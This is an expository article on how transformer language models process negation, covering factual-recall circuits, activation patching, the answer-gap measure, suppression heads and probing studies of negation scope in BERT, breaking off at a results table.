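# Locating the attention heads and MLP components that process negation in transformers

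## How transformers recall facts, and how researchers find which parts do the work

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour, including how it handles negation, by how its internal parts work. A language model that completes "The capital of Spain is" with "Madrid" should complete "The capital of Spain is not" with something else, such as "Paris", but it often fails to. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation word such as "not", "n't" or "never". When a model had answered the plain prompt correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated prompt in 37% to 71% of cases.

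To find the parts that respond to the "not", researchers run a model on both prompts, compare its internal states, and then alter those states to see how the answer changes. "Madrid" is the affirmative answer, the one given to the prompt without negation. An alternative answer, such as "Paris", fits the negated prompt. Most of these experiments start from earlier work on how a model arrives at "Madrid".

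### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the running example, "Spain" is the subject token because it names the entity the prompt is about. "The capital of" contains the relation tokens, which specify the attribute of Spain in question. The last token of the prompt, "is" in the affirmative version and "not" in the negated one, occupies the answer position, where the model predicts the next token.

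The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. No layer overwrites a vector. Each layer adds to it, so the vector at any position is a running total, and researchers call this total the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step that one layer takes as

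x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, a is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. Each weight depends on how well the query, a vector computed at the current position, matches the key, a vector computed at the position being weighted. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream. A head's output can therefore change because the weights or the values change, and several experiments on negation depend on distinguishing these two causes. Papers label heads by layer and number, so L17H2 is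 head 2 in layer 17.

In models that predict text from left to right, no head can attend to a later position, so the vector at "Spain" is identical whether or not the word "not" follows.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

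After the last layer, the output matrix turns the vector at the answer position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the output matrix. The logit of "Madrid", for example, is the total of what every head and MLP layer has added to it or subtracted from it.

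### Recalling a fact in three steps

In the standard account of factual recall, MLP layers at the subject tokens first add attributes of the subject to the residual stream. At "Spain", they add something like "Spanish", "Madrid" and "euro", including attributes that the prompt does not ask for. In a prompt that names the subject first, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the vectors at the subject tokens cannot depend on the relation, because it comes later. Next, attention carries information about the relation, such as "the capital of", to the answer position. Attention heads there then attend to "Spain" and extract the attribute that matches the relation.

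The evidence for the first step goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

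Geva and colleagues studied what the vector at the last subject token contains in GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model. They converted the vector into scores over the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. For "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of the 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

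For the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to chosen tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers, whichever tokens came first in the sentence. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output to the answer position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than pass along the most prominent tokens at the subject, since the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector supported at the point of extraction.

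Later work has confirmed this outline, but it also suggests that a fact has no single location in the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the noise experiment on four models, including ones that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, dominated by MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, dominated by attention. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest set of layers that suffices to compute an attribute at the subject. The sets skipped layers, and one fact usually had several sets that worked equally well. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses all of these sets when nobody intervenes.

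Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model can complete a factual sentence correctly without recalling the fact, because the prompt may offer other signals. An experiment on "The capital of Spain is not" can therefore show what happens to a recalled fact only if the model recalls the fact for the affirmative prompt, "The capital of Spain is".

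### Why "not" does not simply add

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, process the subject and the relation separately. This is looser than the chain the three steps suggest, in which the relation selects one attribute from the subject. Some heads attend almost only to the subject and extract facts about it, including irrelevant ones. For example, one head extracts "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asks for a country. Other heads attend almost only to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. For "Germany has capital city", the first group supports words like "Berlin", "Rhine" and "BMW", and the second supports "Berlin", "London" and "Rome", so only "Berlin" gets support from both. A third group of heads attends to the subject and relation together,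 and MLP layers at the answer position also raise the scores of all answers in the right category.

Chughtai and colleagues call such a process additive if several components each raise the right answer's score on their own, their outputs differ in kind, and those outputs reinforce one another on the right answer even when no single one would pick it. Their toy example is a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds one point if a number is even, another adds one point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. So 12 scores +0.5 and passes, while 4 scores −0.5 and fails.

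Negation is harder to explain this way. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give the example "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" can go with any concept, so it has no fixed set of answers to favour alongside those that "amphibian" supports. Suppose that "not" added the same scores to the output in every prompt, including a large push towards "Paris". Asked for a city that is not the country's capital, the model would then give an acceptable answer for Spain and Italy but a wrong one for France. Favouring a different capital would cause the same error for another country, and raising the scores of all cities equally would not change their order. To work in general, "not" has to change what the other tokens contribute. It could do so by altering where heads attend, or by combining with the concept it negates before anything reaches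 the output.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Two methods observe the model without altering its computation. One is probing, which means training a small classifier on internal vectors to predict a property, such as whether the prompt contains a negation word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any later part of the model uses it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives this limitation as the reason the study of factual recall moved on to causal methods. In the running example, a probe at the answer position would succeed trivially because the token there is "not" itself.

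The logit lens applies the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Direct logit attribution applies the same calculation to the output of a single head or MLP layer, which gives that component's direct contribution to each logit. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, Chughtai and colleagues could split its contribution further, into the parts that came from the subject tokens and from the relation tokens. These methods are approximate, most of all in early layers. They also miss indirect effects. For example, a head may determine the answer by changing where a later head attends, while contributing almost nothing directly to any logit.

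Activation patching tests cause and effect. The experimenter runs the model on the two paired prompts, stores an internal value from one run, and puts it in place of the corresponding value in the other. As the negated prompt is longer, Yoon and colleagues align the tokens that the two prompts share and skip the inserted negation word. The exchange can go in either direction, and the directions answer different questions:

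- Putting the affirmative value into the negated run shows whether the effect of negation depends on that component. If it does, the model swings back towards "Madrid".
- Putting the negated value into the affirmative run shows whether the component can produce the effect by itself, with everything else as it was.

Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both carry the "not" to the answer position and either is enough. Replacing one head's output in the negated run with its output from the affirmative run then changes little, because the other head still carries the "not", whereas copying one head's output from the negated run into the affirmative run changes a great deal. If the model needs both heads, the pattern reverses. Given how much redundancy Hochman and colleagues found in plain recall, a weak effect in one direction is poor evidence that a component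 plays no part in negation.

Patching also detects only differences between the two runs. A head that contributes equally to "Madrid" on both prompts has a patching effect of zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it. A large effect, meanwhile, does not show what a component computes. For example, replacing the entire residual stream at the answer position after the last layer with its value from the affirmative prompt reproduces that prompt's output exactly, but gives no information about how the model processes negation.

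Path patching limits the exchange to one route through the model, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. Zhou and colleagues replace the attention outputs at the answer position in a few layers, hold the attention weights of all other layers at their values from the negated prompt, and let the MLP layers recompute. Yoon and colleagues exchange a smaller piece, the part of an attention layer's output that comes from one group of tokens. They subtract it and add the matching part from the paired prompt. This can show, for example, that the effect of "not" passes through the tokens "the capital of". Determining whether the attention weights or the values made the difference requires a further experiment that exchanges them separately.

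A model has too many neurons to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effect of patching each one instead. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation, which is how steeply the measure responds to a very small change in the activation. This gives estimates for all neurons at once. The method assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change, which may be false for large changes, so researchers have to confirm the highest-ranked neurons by actually patching them.

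Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs no paired prompt. The crudest form sets the component's output to zero. This can give later layers an input unlike any in training, so a worse answer may reflect general damage. Setting the output to its average over many prompts disrupts the model less. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops a position from attending to certain others. They blocked several adjacent layers together because the information might already have moved between positions in an earlier layer. Zhou and colleagues instead let a head attend only to its own position and to the first token of the input, where heads tend to place their weight when they have no particular function to perform. In six models, those two tokens already receive between 64% and 80% of the attention from the answer position, averaged over all heads, so this ablation stays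 fairly close to normal operation. With any form of ablation, later components may compensate for the missing one, and the measured effect then understates its role.

Finally, steering adds a direction to the residual stream or subtracts one from it. Yoon and colleagues average the difference between the negated and affirmative vectors at the answer position over many pairs of prompts, then subtract that average from the vector in a new negated prompt. If the model returns to "Madrid", then "not" changes the vector at that position in much the same way from one question to the next. Separate tests are needed to find which heads or neurons produce that change and which respond to it.

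### The answer gap and the gap shift

All the interventions need a measure of how far the model leans towards an alternative. The answer gap is the score of the alternative answer minus the score of the affirmative answer:

g = s("Paris") − s("Madrid")

For single-token answers, s can be either the logit or the log-probability, because the two differ by a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the gap. For longer answers, Yoon and colleagues add up the tokens' log-probabilities. A negative gap means the model gives "Madrid" the higher probability, and each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

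Take a model whose gap is −4 on "The capital of Spain is", which makes "Madrid" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". On "The capital of Spain is not" the gap is −1, and "Madrid" is still 2.7 times as probable. The negation has therefore moved the gap by 3. Now the experimenter restores one head to its affirmative value in the negated run, and the gap falls to −3. The gap shift is the share of negation's effect that the intervention has undone:

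gap shift = (g negated − g patched) / (g negated − g affirmative) = (−1 − (−3)) / (−1 − (−4)) = 2/3

A shift of 0 means that the intervention left the gap unchanged, and a shift of 1 means that it restored the gap to its affirmative value. The shift can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. Yoon and colleagues average the shift over all their pairs. A pair whose gap barely changed under negation can weigh heavily in that average because its denominator is close to zero.

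The model in this example still gives the wrong answer to the negated prompt, although it has plainly responded to the "not". Zhou and colleagues therefore use two scores. Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which the gap is positive. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the gap is higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one. The Spanish example raises sensitivity but lowers negative accuracy.

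The gap does not show which of its two terms has changed. Raising "Madrid" by 2 shifts the gap by the same amount as lowering "Paris" by 2. The gap also does not change when something raises both cities equally, such as a head that supports capitals in general. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work for this reason. It measured only the difference between two names, so it explained how the model selects one name over the other but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

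### Three accounts of negation

On the first account, the model extracts "Madrid" at the answer position as it would without the "not", and later heads or MLP layers then suppress it. Classical theories of human negation similarly hold that people first represent the plain statement and then revise it. Zhou and colleagues formulate a version for prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", in which the model first promotes animals and then suppresses amphibians. The idea is somewhat plausible because, even in tasks without negation, some heads lower the scores of the tokens they attend to. If it is right, the logit lens at the answer position should show "Madrid" rising through the middle layers of the negated run and then falling. The heads that read from "Spain" should attend to it as strongly as they do without the "not". Some later component should contribute negatively to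 "Madrid", and ablating that component should bring "Madrid" back.

In the second account, negation weakens the extraction itself. The attributes of Spain are available at the subject, but the "not" makes the extracting heads attend to it less, so less of "Madrid" reaches the answer position. Yoon and colleagues call this weakened retrieval. It predicts lower attention weights from the answer position to "Spain", a smaller rise of "Madrid" in the middle layers, and a return of "Madrid" when the experimenter restores those heads' output. No component needs to write against the affirmative answer. Both this account and late suppression lower the score of "Madrid", and researchers use the word "suppression" for both, so the sign of a head's contribution matters as much as its change. For example, a drop in a head's contribution to "Madrid" from +3 to +1 fits weakened extraction, while a drop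 from 0 to −2 fits late suppression, even though both move the answer gap by 2.

On the third account, the model constructs a positive representation of the negated concept. Attention brings "not" together with the words it negates, and the model forms a new meaning from the combination, so that "not gas" becomes "solid". Zhou and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with suppression and derive it partly from neuroscience. It predicts that information about the "not" reaches the position of the negated words in fairly early layers, and that attention outputs in the middle layers then promote suitable alternatives when decoded with the logit lens. Ablating those outputs should reduce support for "solid", whereas the other two accounts predict more support for "gas".

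How easily construction can work depends on the prompt. In "a substance that is not a gas", the negated word comes after "not", so the model can combine the two at that word's position, and few possibilities remain. In "The capital of Spain is not", nothing follows the negation word, so any combining has to happen at the answer position, and "a capital other than Spain's" leaves nearly two hundred cities to choose from. A model could also use different mechanisms for the two prompts, or several at once on the same prompt.

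## Attention heads that suppress answers in tasks without negation

Late suppression is a natural first guess for how transformers process negation because researchers had already found attention heads that suppress particular tokens in tasks without negation. Zhou and colleagues cite these heads in support of their suppression hypothesis, but they also cite earlier evidence that models tend to promote tokens rather than suppress them.

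### Negative name movers in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

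Wang and colleagues explain most of this with a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the answer position to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. To find the heads that act directly on the output, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" for the name movers but increased it for two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10. These two, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the score of whatever name they attend to, so in the intact model they lower the score of the right answer.

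Wang and colleagues checked this against the heads' weights. They took the vector at a name token after the first MLP layer, computed what the head would write if it attended only to that token, reversed the sign, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. The name was among the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

Removing these heads one at a time shows almost none of their combined effect. When every head outside the circuit was set to an average output, "Mary" led by about 3.1 logits. Removing L11H10 as well left the lead at 3.13, removing L10H7 instead raised it to 3.27, and removing both raised it to 4.07. Together, the two heads therefore reduce the lead by nearly one logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since a less confident prediction incurs a lower training loss when it is wrong.

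GPT-2 Small excludes the wrong answer, "John", differently, mainly by redirecting attention, which resembles weakened extraction more than late suppression. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". When the researchers replaced these four heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences where the two names' roles were reversed, "Mary" went from leading "John" by 3.55 logits to trailing by 3.16.

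Other models do lower the wrong name directly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined how three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters chose between a correct name and a repeated one. In each model, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. From the answer position, the three selected heads put an average of 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention on the second occurrence of the repeated name, and they lowered that name's score. A suppressing head can therefore help or hurt the right answer, depending on which token it attends to.

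### Copy suppression

L10H7 does not act only on names. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, describe a more general algorithm, copy suppression, which takes three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model raise the score of "love", a word that has just appeared. By layer 10, the vector at the answer position already leans towards it.
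2. The query that L10H7 computes from this vector matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's output lowers the score of "love".

When the researchers ablated L10H7, the model continued the sentence with "love and love". They estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour across the full range of the model's text. L11H10 also performs copy suppression, but to a lesser extent.

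The algorithm acts only on a token that the model is about to predict and that also occurs earlier in the text. In "The capital of Spain is not", the model may be about to predict "Madrid", but the word doesn't occur earlier, so copy suppression in this form cannot remove it. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" contains the negated word, so L10H7 could make "amphibian" less likely there. But it could do the same in "An animal that is an amphibian is a", because none of the three steps depends on a negation word.

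Copy suppression may also matter less in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that copy-suppression heads apply about 1.1 logits of suppression in a model with 410 million parameters, or about 25% of the right answer's usual lead. In a model with 12 billion parameters, they apply 0.2 logits, or about 5%. The paper attributes this to smaller models overshooting in the middle layers and correcting for it in later layers, while larger models need less correction.

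This kind of suppression follows the prediction, so it weakens when the prediction does. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%. Backup heads had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers had become less negative, with L10H7 even starting to support the right answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that suppression also weakened after damage to the heads that retrieve the answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, this weakening, backup activity and the final rescaling step together restored about 0.55 logits.

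### Recalling several answers and lowering the ones already listed

A closer precedent for suppressing "Madrid" involves recalling facts from the model's weights. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists with three correct answers, which left between 116 and 1,285 lists per model and topic.

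Yan and Jia's results suggest that when a model has written "Beijing" and "Shanghai" and must name a third Chinese city, it promotes all the cities it knows and then suppresses the two it has listed, rather than avoiding promoting those two in the first place. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at the answer position. In the middle layers, attention outputs raise the score of "China". From the middle layers onwards, MLP outputs raise the scores of all three cities, including the two already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and MLP outputs lower the scores of the listed cities.

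To find out where the late suppression comes from, Yan and Jia split each attention layer's output by the tokens it had read from. The part read from the listed answers gave those answers negative scores. They also blocked attention from the answer position to these tokens and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. With access to the listed answers, the late MLP layers lowered the scores of those answers and raised the scores of the cities still to come. An MLP layer cannot read other positions, so it probably amplifies a signal that attention has brought in. Attention to "China" also affects the score of the word "China", which is a wrong answer, and this effect changes from positive to negative at around layer 28.

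This evidence shows the order of the steps more clearly than what causes them. It rests mainly on the logit lens, with a single prompt template for each model and topic. Yan and Jia also added noise to the listed answers and then restored individual components, which changed the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55. The listed answers also help the model recall new ones, though, so the experiment shows that these tokens matter but doesn't isolate their role in preventing repetition.

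Yan and Jia counted a head as suppressing a token if its score for that token was more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer, and as promoting the token if the score was more than one standard deviation above it. Most heads did both, and heads that promoted more often also suppressed more often. A search for dedicated "suppression heads" on negated prompts could therefore miss much of the effect.

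Llama and Mistral can therefore recall an answer and lower its score a few layers later. In a list, however, the unwanted answer is already in the text, so attention heads can attend to it. Repeating an item is also wrong in any list of distinct answers, so the model doesn't need a word like "not" to trigger the suppression.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

To suppress "Madrid" in "The capital of Spain is not", a head could attend to "Spain" and lower the score of its capital. Heads with suitable weights exist, as Elhelo and Geva (2024) found in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method runs no text through the model. For each head, they compute the matrix

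M = E W U

where E holds the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, W combines the head's value and output weights, and U is the model's output matrix. The entry for "Spain" and "Madrid" estimates how far the head raises "Madrid" when it attends to "Spain". In most of the models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the token vectors through the first MLP layer.

They count a head as implementing the relation "country to capital" if, for at least 15% of their country–capital pairs, the capital is among the ten highest-scoring tokens (25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary) in the country's row. To find heads that lower the capital's score, they reverse the signs and count again. The table gives the number of heads that passed the threshold for two relations.

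| Model | Raise a word's antonym | Raise a country's capital | Lower a country's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 60 | 19 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 17 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 26 | 5 |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 31 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 26 | 10 |

The threshold is low, but random matrices rarely pass it. Across all the relations they studied, Elhelo and Geva found that 250 heads and 5 random matrices qualified for GPT-2 XL, and no random matrix qualified for the other five models. The heads vary widely in strength. The strongest capital-lowering head in Llama 3.1 70B covers 84% of the pairs, while the only one in Llama 3.1 8B covers 18%.

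The weights also predict what heads do on real text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-based scores for lowering the capital correlate at 0.87 with the heads' outputs on simple prompts such as "This is a document about Spain". When Elhelo and Geva removed the 19 heads in this model with the highest scores for raising the capital, accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" fell from 89% to 22%. They did not run this test on heads that lower the capital.

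The matrix M describes what a head writes when it attends to a token. It leaves out the query and key weights, which determine whether the head attends to that token. For example, the weights of L8H11 in GPT-2 Small indicate that it copies 88% of names. It copied only 23% when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% when the prompt included two examples of copied names.

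The same gap affects the antonym heads, which are relevant to construction. A head that turns "hot" into "cold" could help a model complete a sentence about something that is "not hot", but it would produce "cold" whenever it attended to "hot", with or without the "not". It also could not help with "not Madrid", because "Madrid" has no antonym.

### What an experiment on "not" would have to show

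A head might attend to "Spain" and lower "Madrid" by one logit on both "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Spain is not". Ablating it in the negated run would raise "Madrid", so the head would look like part of the negation mechanism, but patching its output between the two runs would have no effect. An experiment supports late suppression of the recalled answer only if it finds components that lower "Madrid" more when "not" is present.

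In this prompt, "Spain" comes before "not", so its keys and values are the same in both runs. The negation word can strengthen what a head writes from "Spain" only by changing the query at the answer position, so that the head attends to "Spain" more. If so, restoring the head's attention weights from the affirmative run should bring "Madrid" back. Alternatively, the head could read from the position of "not", where earlier layers may already have combined the negation with the recalled fact. If the negation word comes before the subject, the values at the subject can change too, so the experimenter has to swap attention weights and values separately.

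The activity of heads that suppress whatever the model is about to predict should also depend on how strongly the model favors "Madrid" before they act. If "not" weakens extraction, these heads should become less active on the negated prompt, as such heads did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. If the model suppresses "Madrid" late, they should become more active.

Experimenters also need to report the scores of both answers, not just the gap between them. Yoon and colleagues restored only the part of one Gemma 3 head's output that came from the subject tokens (which they call "answer tokens"). This raised the log-probability of the affirmative answer by 0.129 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028, so most of the change in the gap came from the affirmative answer. Only the sign of the head's direct contribution on the negated prompt would show whether the head suppresses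 that answer or supports it less. Candidate heads also need to be tested together, because removing just one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small had almost no effect, whichever one was removed.

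## Finding the negation word and its scope

Before "not" can change an answer, a model has to detect the word and work out what it applies to, which linguists call its scope. "The capital of Spain is not" has only one clause, so the model mainly has to detect the "not". Scope matters more in "The man who did not call is the mayor". Here "not" applies only to the calling, so the man didn't call, but he is the mayor. Moving "not" to give "The man who did call is not the mayor" reverses both facts.

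A component that only detects "not" responds to both "The man who did not call is the mayor" and "The man who called is not the mayor", so it can't determine whether to deny that the man called or that he is the mayor. Adding simple rules for scope doesn't solve this. A model that negated everything after "not" would wrongly deny that the man in the first sentence is the mayor. A model that negated only the next word would negate "even" instead of "call" in "The man who did not even call".

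A left-to-right model can connect "not" with "call" only at "call" or later. Attention heads at "mayor" can also read from the position of "not", but the model must not apply the negation there.

### Attention to the negation word in BERT

The early experiments used text encoders, mainly BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words and let every position attend to both earlier and later words. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether some heads mark scope directly. In such a head, "call" would attend mostly to "not", while "mayor" would attend mostly to something else. They treated each head as a classifier that places a word inside the scope if its largest attention weight falls on the negation word, and compared the results with human annotations of scope in Sherlock Holmes stories.

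Each head's F1 score combines its precision and recall in identifying the scope, and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. The average head in BERT-base scored 9.0, and the best of the 144, head 4 in layer 8, scored 53.8. About 76.2% of the words this head placed inside the scope belonged there, but it found only 41.5% of the words in the scope. Position alone does not explain the result, because a head that always attended to a fixed offset, such as the previous word, would score at most 20.4. The same head also scored highest on a set of reviews annotated under different rules.

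The score is less impressive next to another baseline, which places every word inside the scope and gets an F1 of 50.7. The best heads in BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large scored below that, at 41.0, 31.1 and 32.3 respectively. Zhao and Bethard consider this baseline unrealistic because a head is not given the location of the negation word in advance.

They then fine-tuned the models to label scope in 662 training examples, with curly brackets around the negation word so that the models did not have to find it. As a control, they trained other copies on arbitrary labels for each word, a task that requires memorisation but no knowledge of negation. BERT-base reached an F1 of 92.8 on the scope task. The F1 of its best head rose to 67.7, compared with 53.1 after the control task, and the largest gains were in layers 6 to 10. In the two large models, the average head did not improve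 significantly more than after the control task. Yet these models labelled scope at least as well as BERT-base, so they probably rely on something other than this attention pattern.

These results are correlational because Zhao and Bethard did not remove or alter any head to see whether the model's scope labels changed. The same limit applies to *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025), which measured how much attention large language models give to negation words. Within a model family, this measure tracked accuracy on negation tasks better than model size did.

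### Scope or clause boundaries?

Besides using attention, a model can encode scope in its word vectors. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for traces of "not" in the vectors of other words. They trained probes on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. Each probe received the vector of one randomly chosen word and predicted whether "not" occurred anywhere in the sentence. The researchers excluded "not" itself and auxiliaries such as "did", which would have made the task too easy. The probes were right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

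If a model encodes the scope of "not", its representations of words inside that scope should be better predictors of whether "not" is present. Those words also tend to be closer to "not", so Kletz and colleagues compared words at the same distance from it. Predictions from words inside the scope were better by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Distance from "not" had a much larger effect than scope did.

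A second set of probes tested whether the models use this information for grammar. "Sam didn't find any books" is grammatical but "Sam found any books" is not, because "any" in this sense needs a word like "not". The researchers masked "any" or "some" and trained probes to predict from another word's vector which one had been masked. On negated sentences, probes on words inside the scope again did better, by 1.4 points in RoBERTa-base and up to 8.7 in RoBERTa-large. The encoding matched the grammatical rule only in part, because the advantage extended to words before "not", where "any" can rarely appear ("Any book was not found by Sam" is ungrammatical).

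A control experiment weakens the case for a special representation of scope. Kletz and colleagues trained new probes on RoBERTa-large to detect "house", "often", "big" or "wrote" instead of "not". These words have no negation scope, but their traces were also stronger within their own clause, by 4.7, 5.5, 1.1 and 3.3 points respectively, compared with 2.6 for "not" in the same model. The comparison is inexact because the scope of "not" doesn't always match the clause, but it suggests that the model mainly encodes which words share a clause.

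That could be enough for the sentence about the mayor, where "not" and "call" share a clause that excludes "is the mayor". It would not be enough for "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", which could mean either that Kim stayed away because of Bob or that Kim went for some other reason. Only the context can settle which. Probes also cannot show whether the model uses the clause information.

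### Swapping internal states in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran a causal test on BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but not necessarily the other way round. Negation reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The researchers built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "plants" in place of "flowers". In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applies to the changed word.

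A version of BERT trained on ordinary inference data classified 94.4% of the affirmative pairs correctly but only 2.2% of the negated ones, so it was treating negated pairs almost exactly like affirmative ones. After further training on some negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs with words that had not appeared under negation in its training data.

Geiger and colleagues asked whether the retrained model follows a simple algorithm that first determines which of the two words is more general, stores the result, and then reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The stored relation would then be separate from the negation. They tested this with interchange interventions, patching a vector from the run on one pair into the run on another and checking whether the answer changed as it would under the algorithm. If the second pair goes from "plants" to "flowers" under negation, patching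 in a vector from a specific-to-general pair should change the answer from "follows" to "does not follow".

After trial runs at 36 locations, they chose the changed word of the second sentence in layer 3 and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer, and reported four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million. However, random effects are a weak baseline because similar words have similar vectors. The largest group covers 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, and the four groups together cover about 9% of the examples.

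The experiment gives causal evidence that, for at least some examples, BERT stores the relation between the words separately from its reversal by negation. The swaps targeted only the relation, so they do not show where the negation is. The experiment also does not test scope, because whenever "not" occurs in these sentences, it applies to the changed word, and the algorithm only has to check whether "not" is there.

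### Function vectors for negation words and scope

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested separately whether two left-to-right models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, could find the negation word and its scope. Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new sentence from a corpus of reviews, with no instructions. In one task, the models had to copy out the negation word. In the other, tags already marked that word, and the models had to give its scope in one of four formats. For "I do not call customer service often", they had to copy out "not call customer service often", put brackets around the words after "not", give the last word in the scope ("often"), or label each token 1 or 0.

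The table shows accuracy in percent, next to the score of a simple rule that requires no understanding of the sentence.

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 (always answer "not") |
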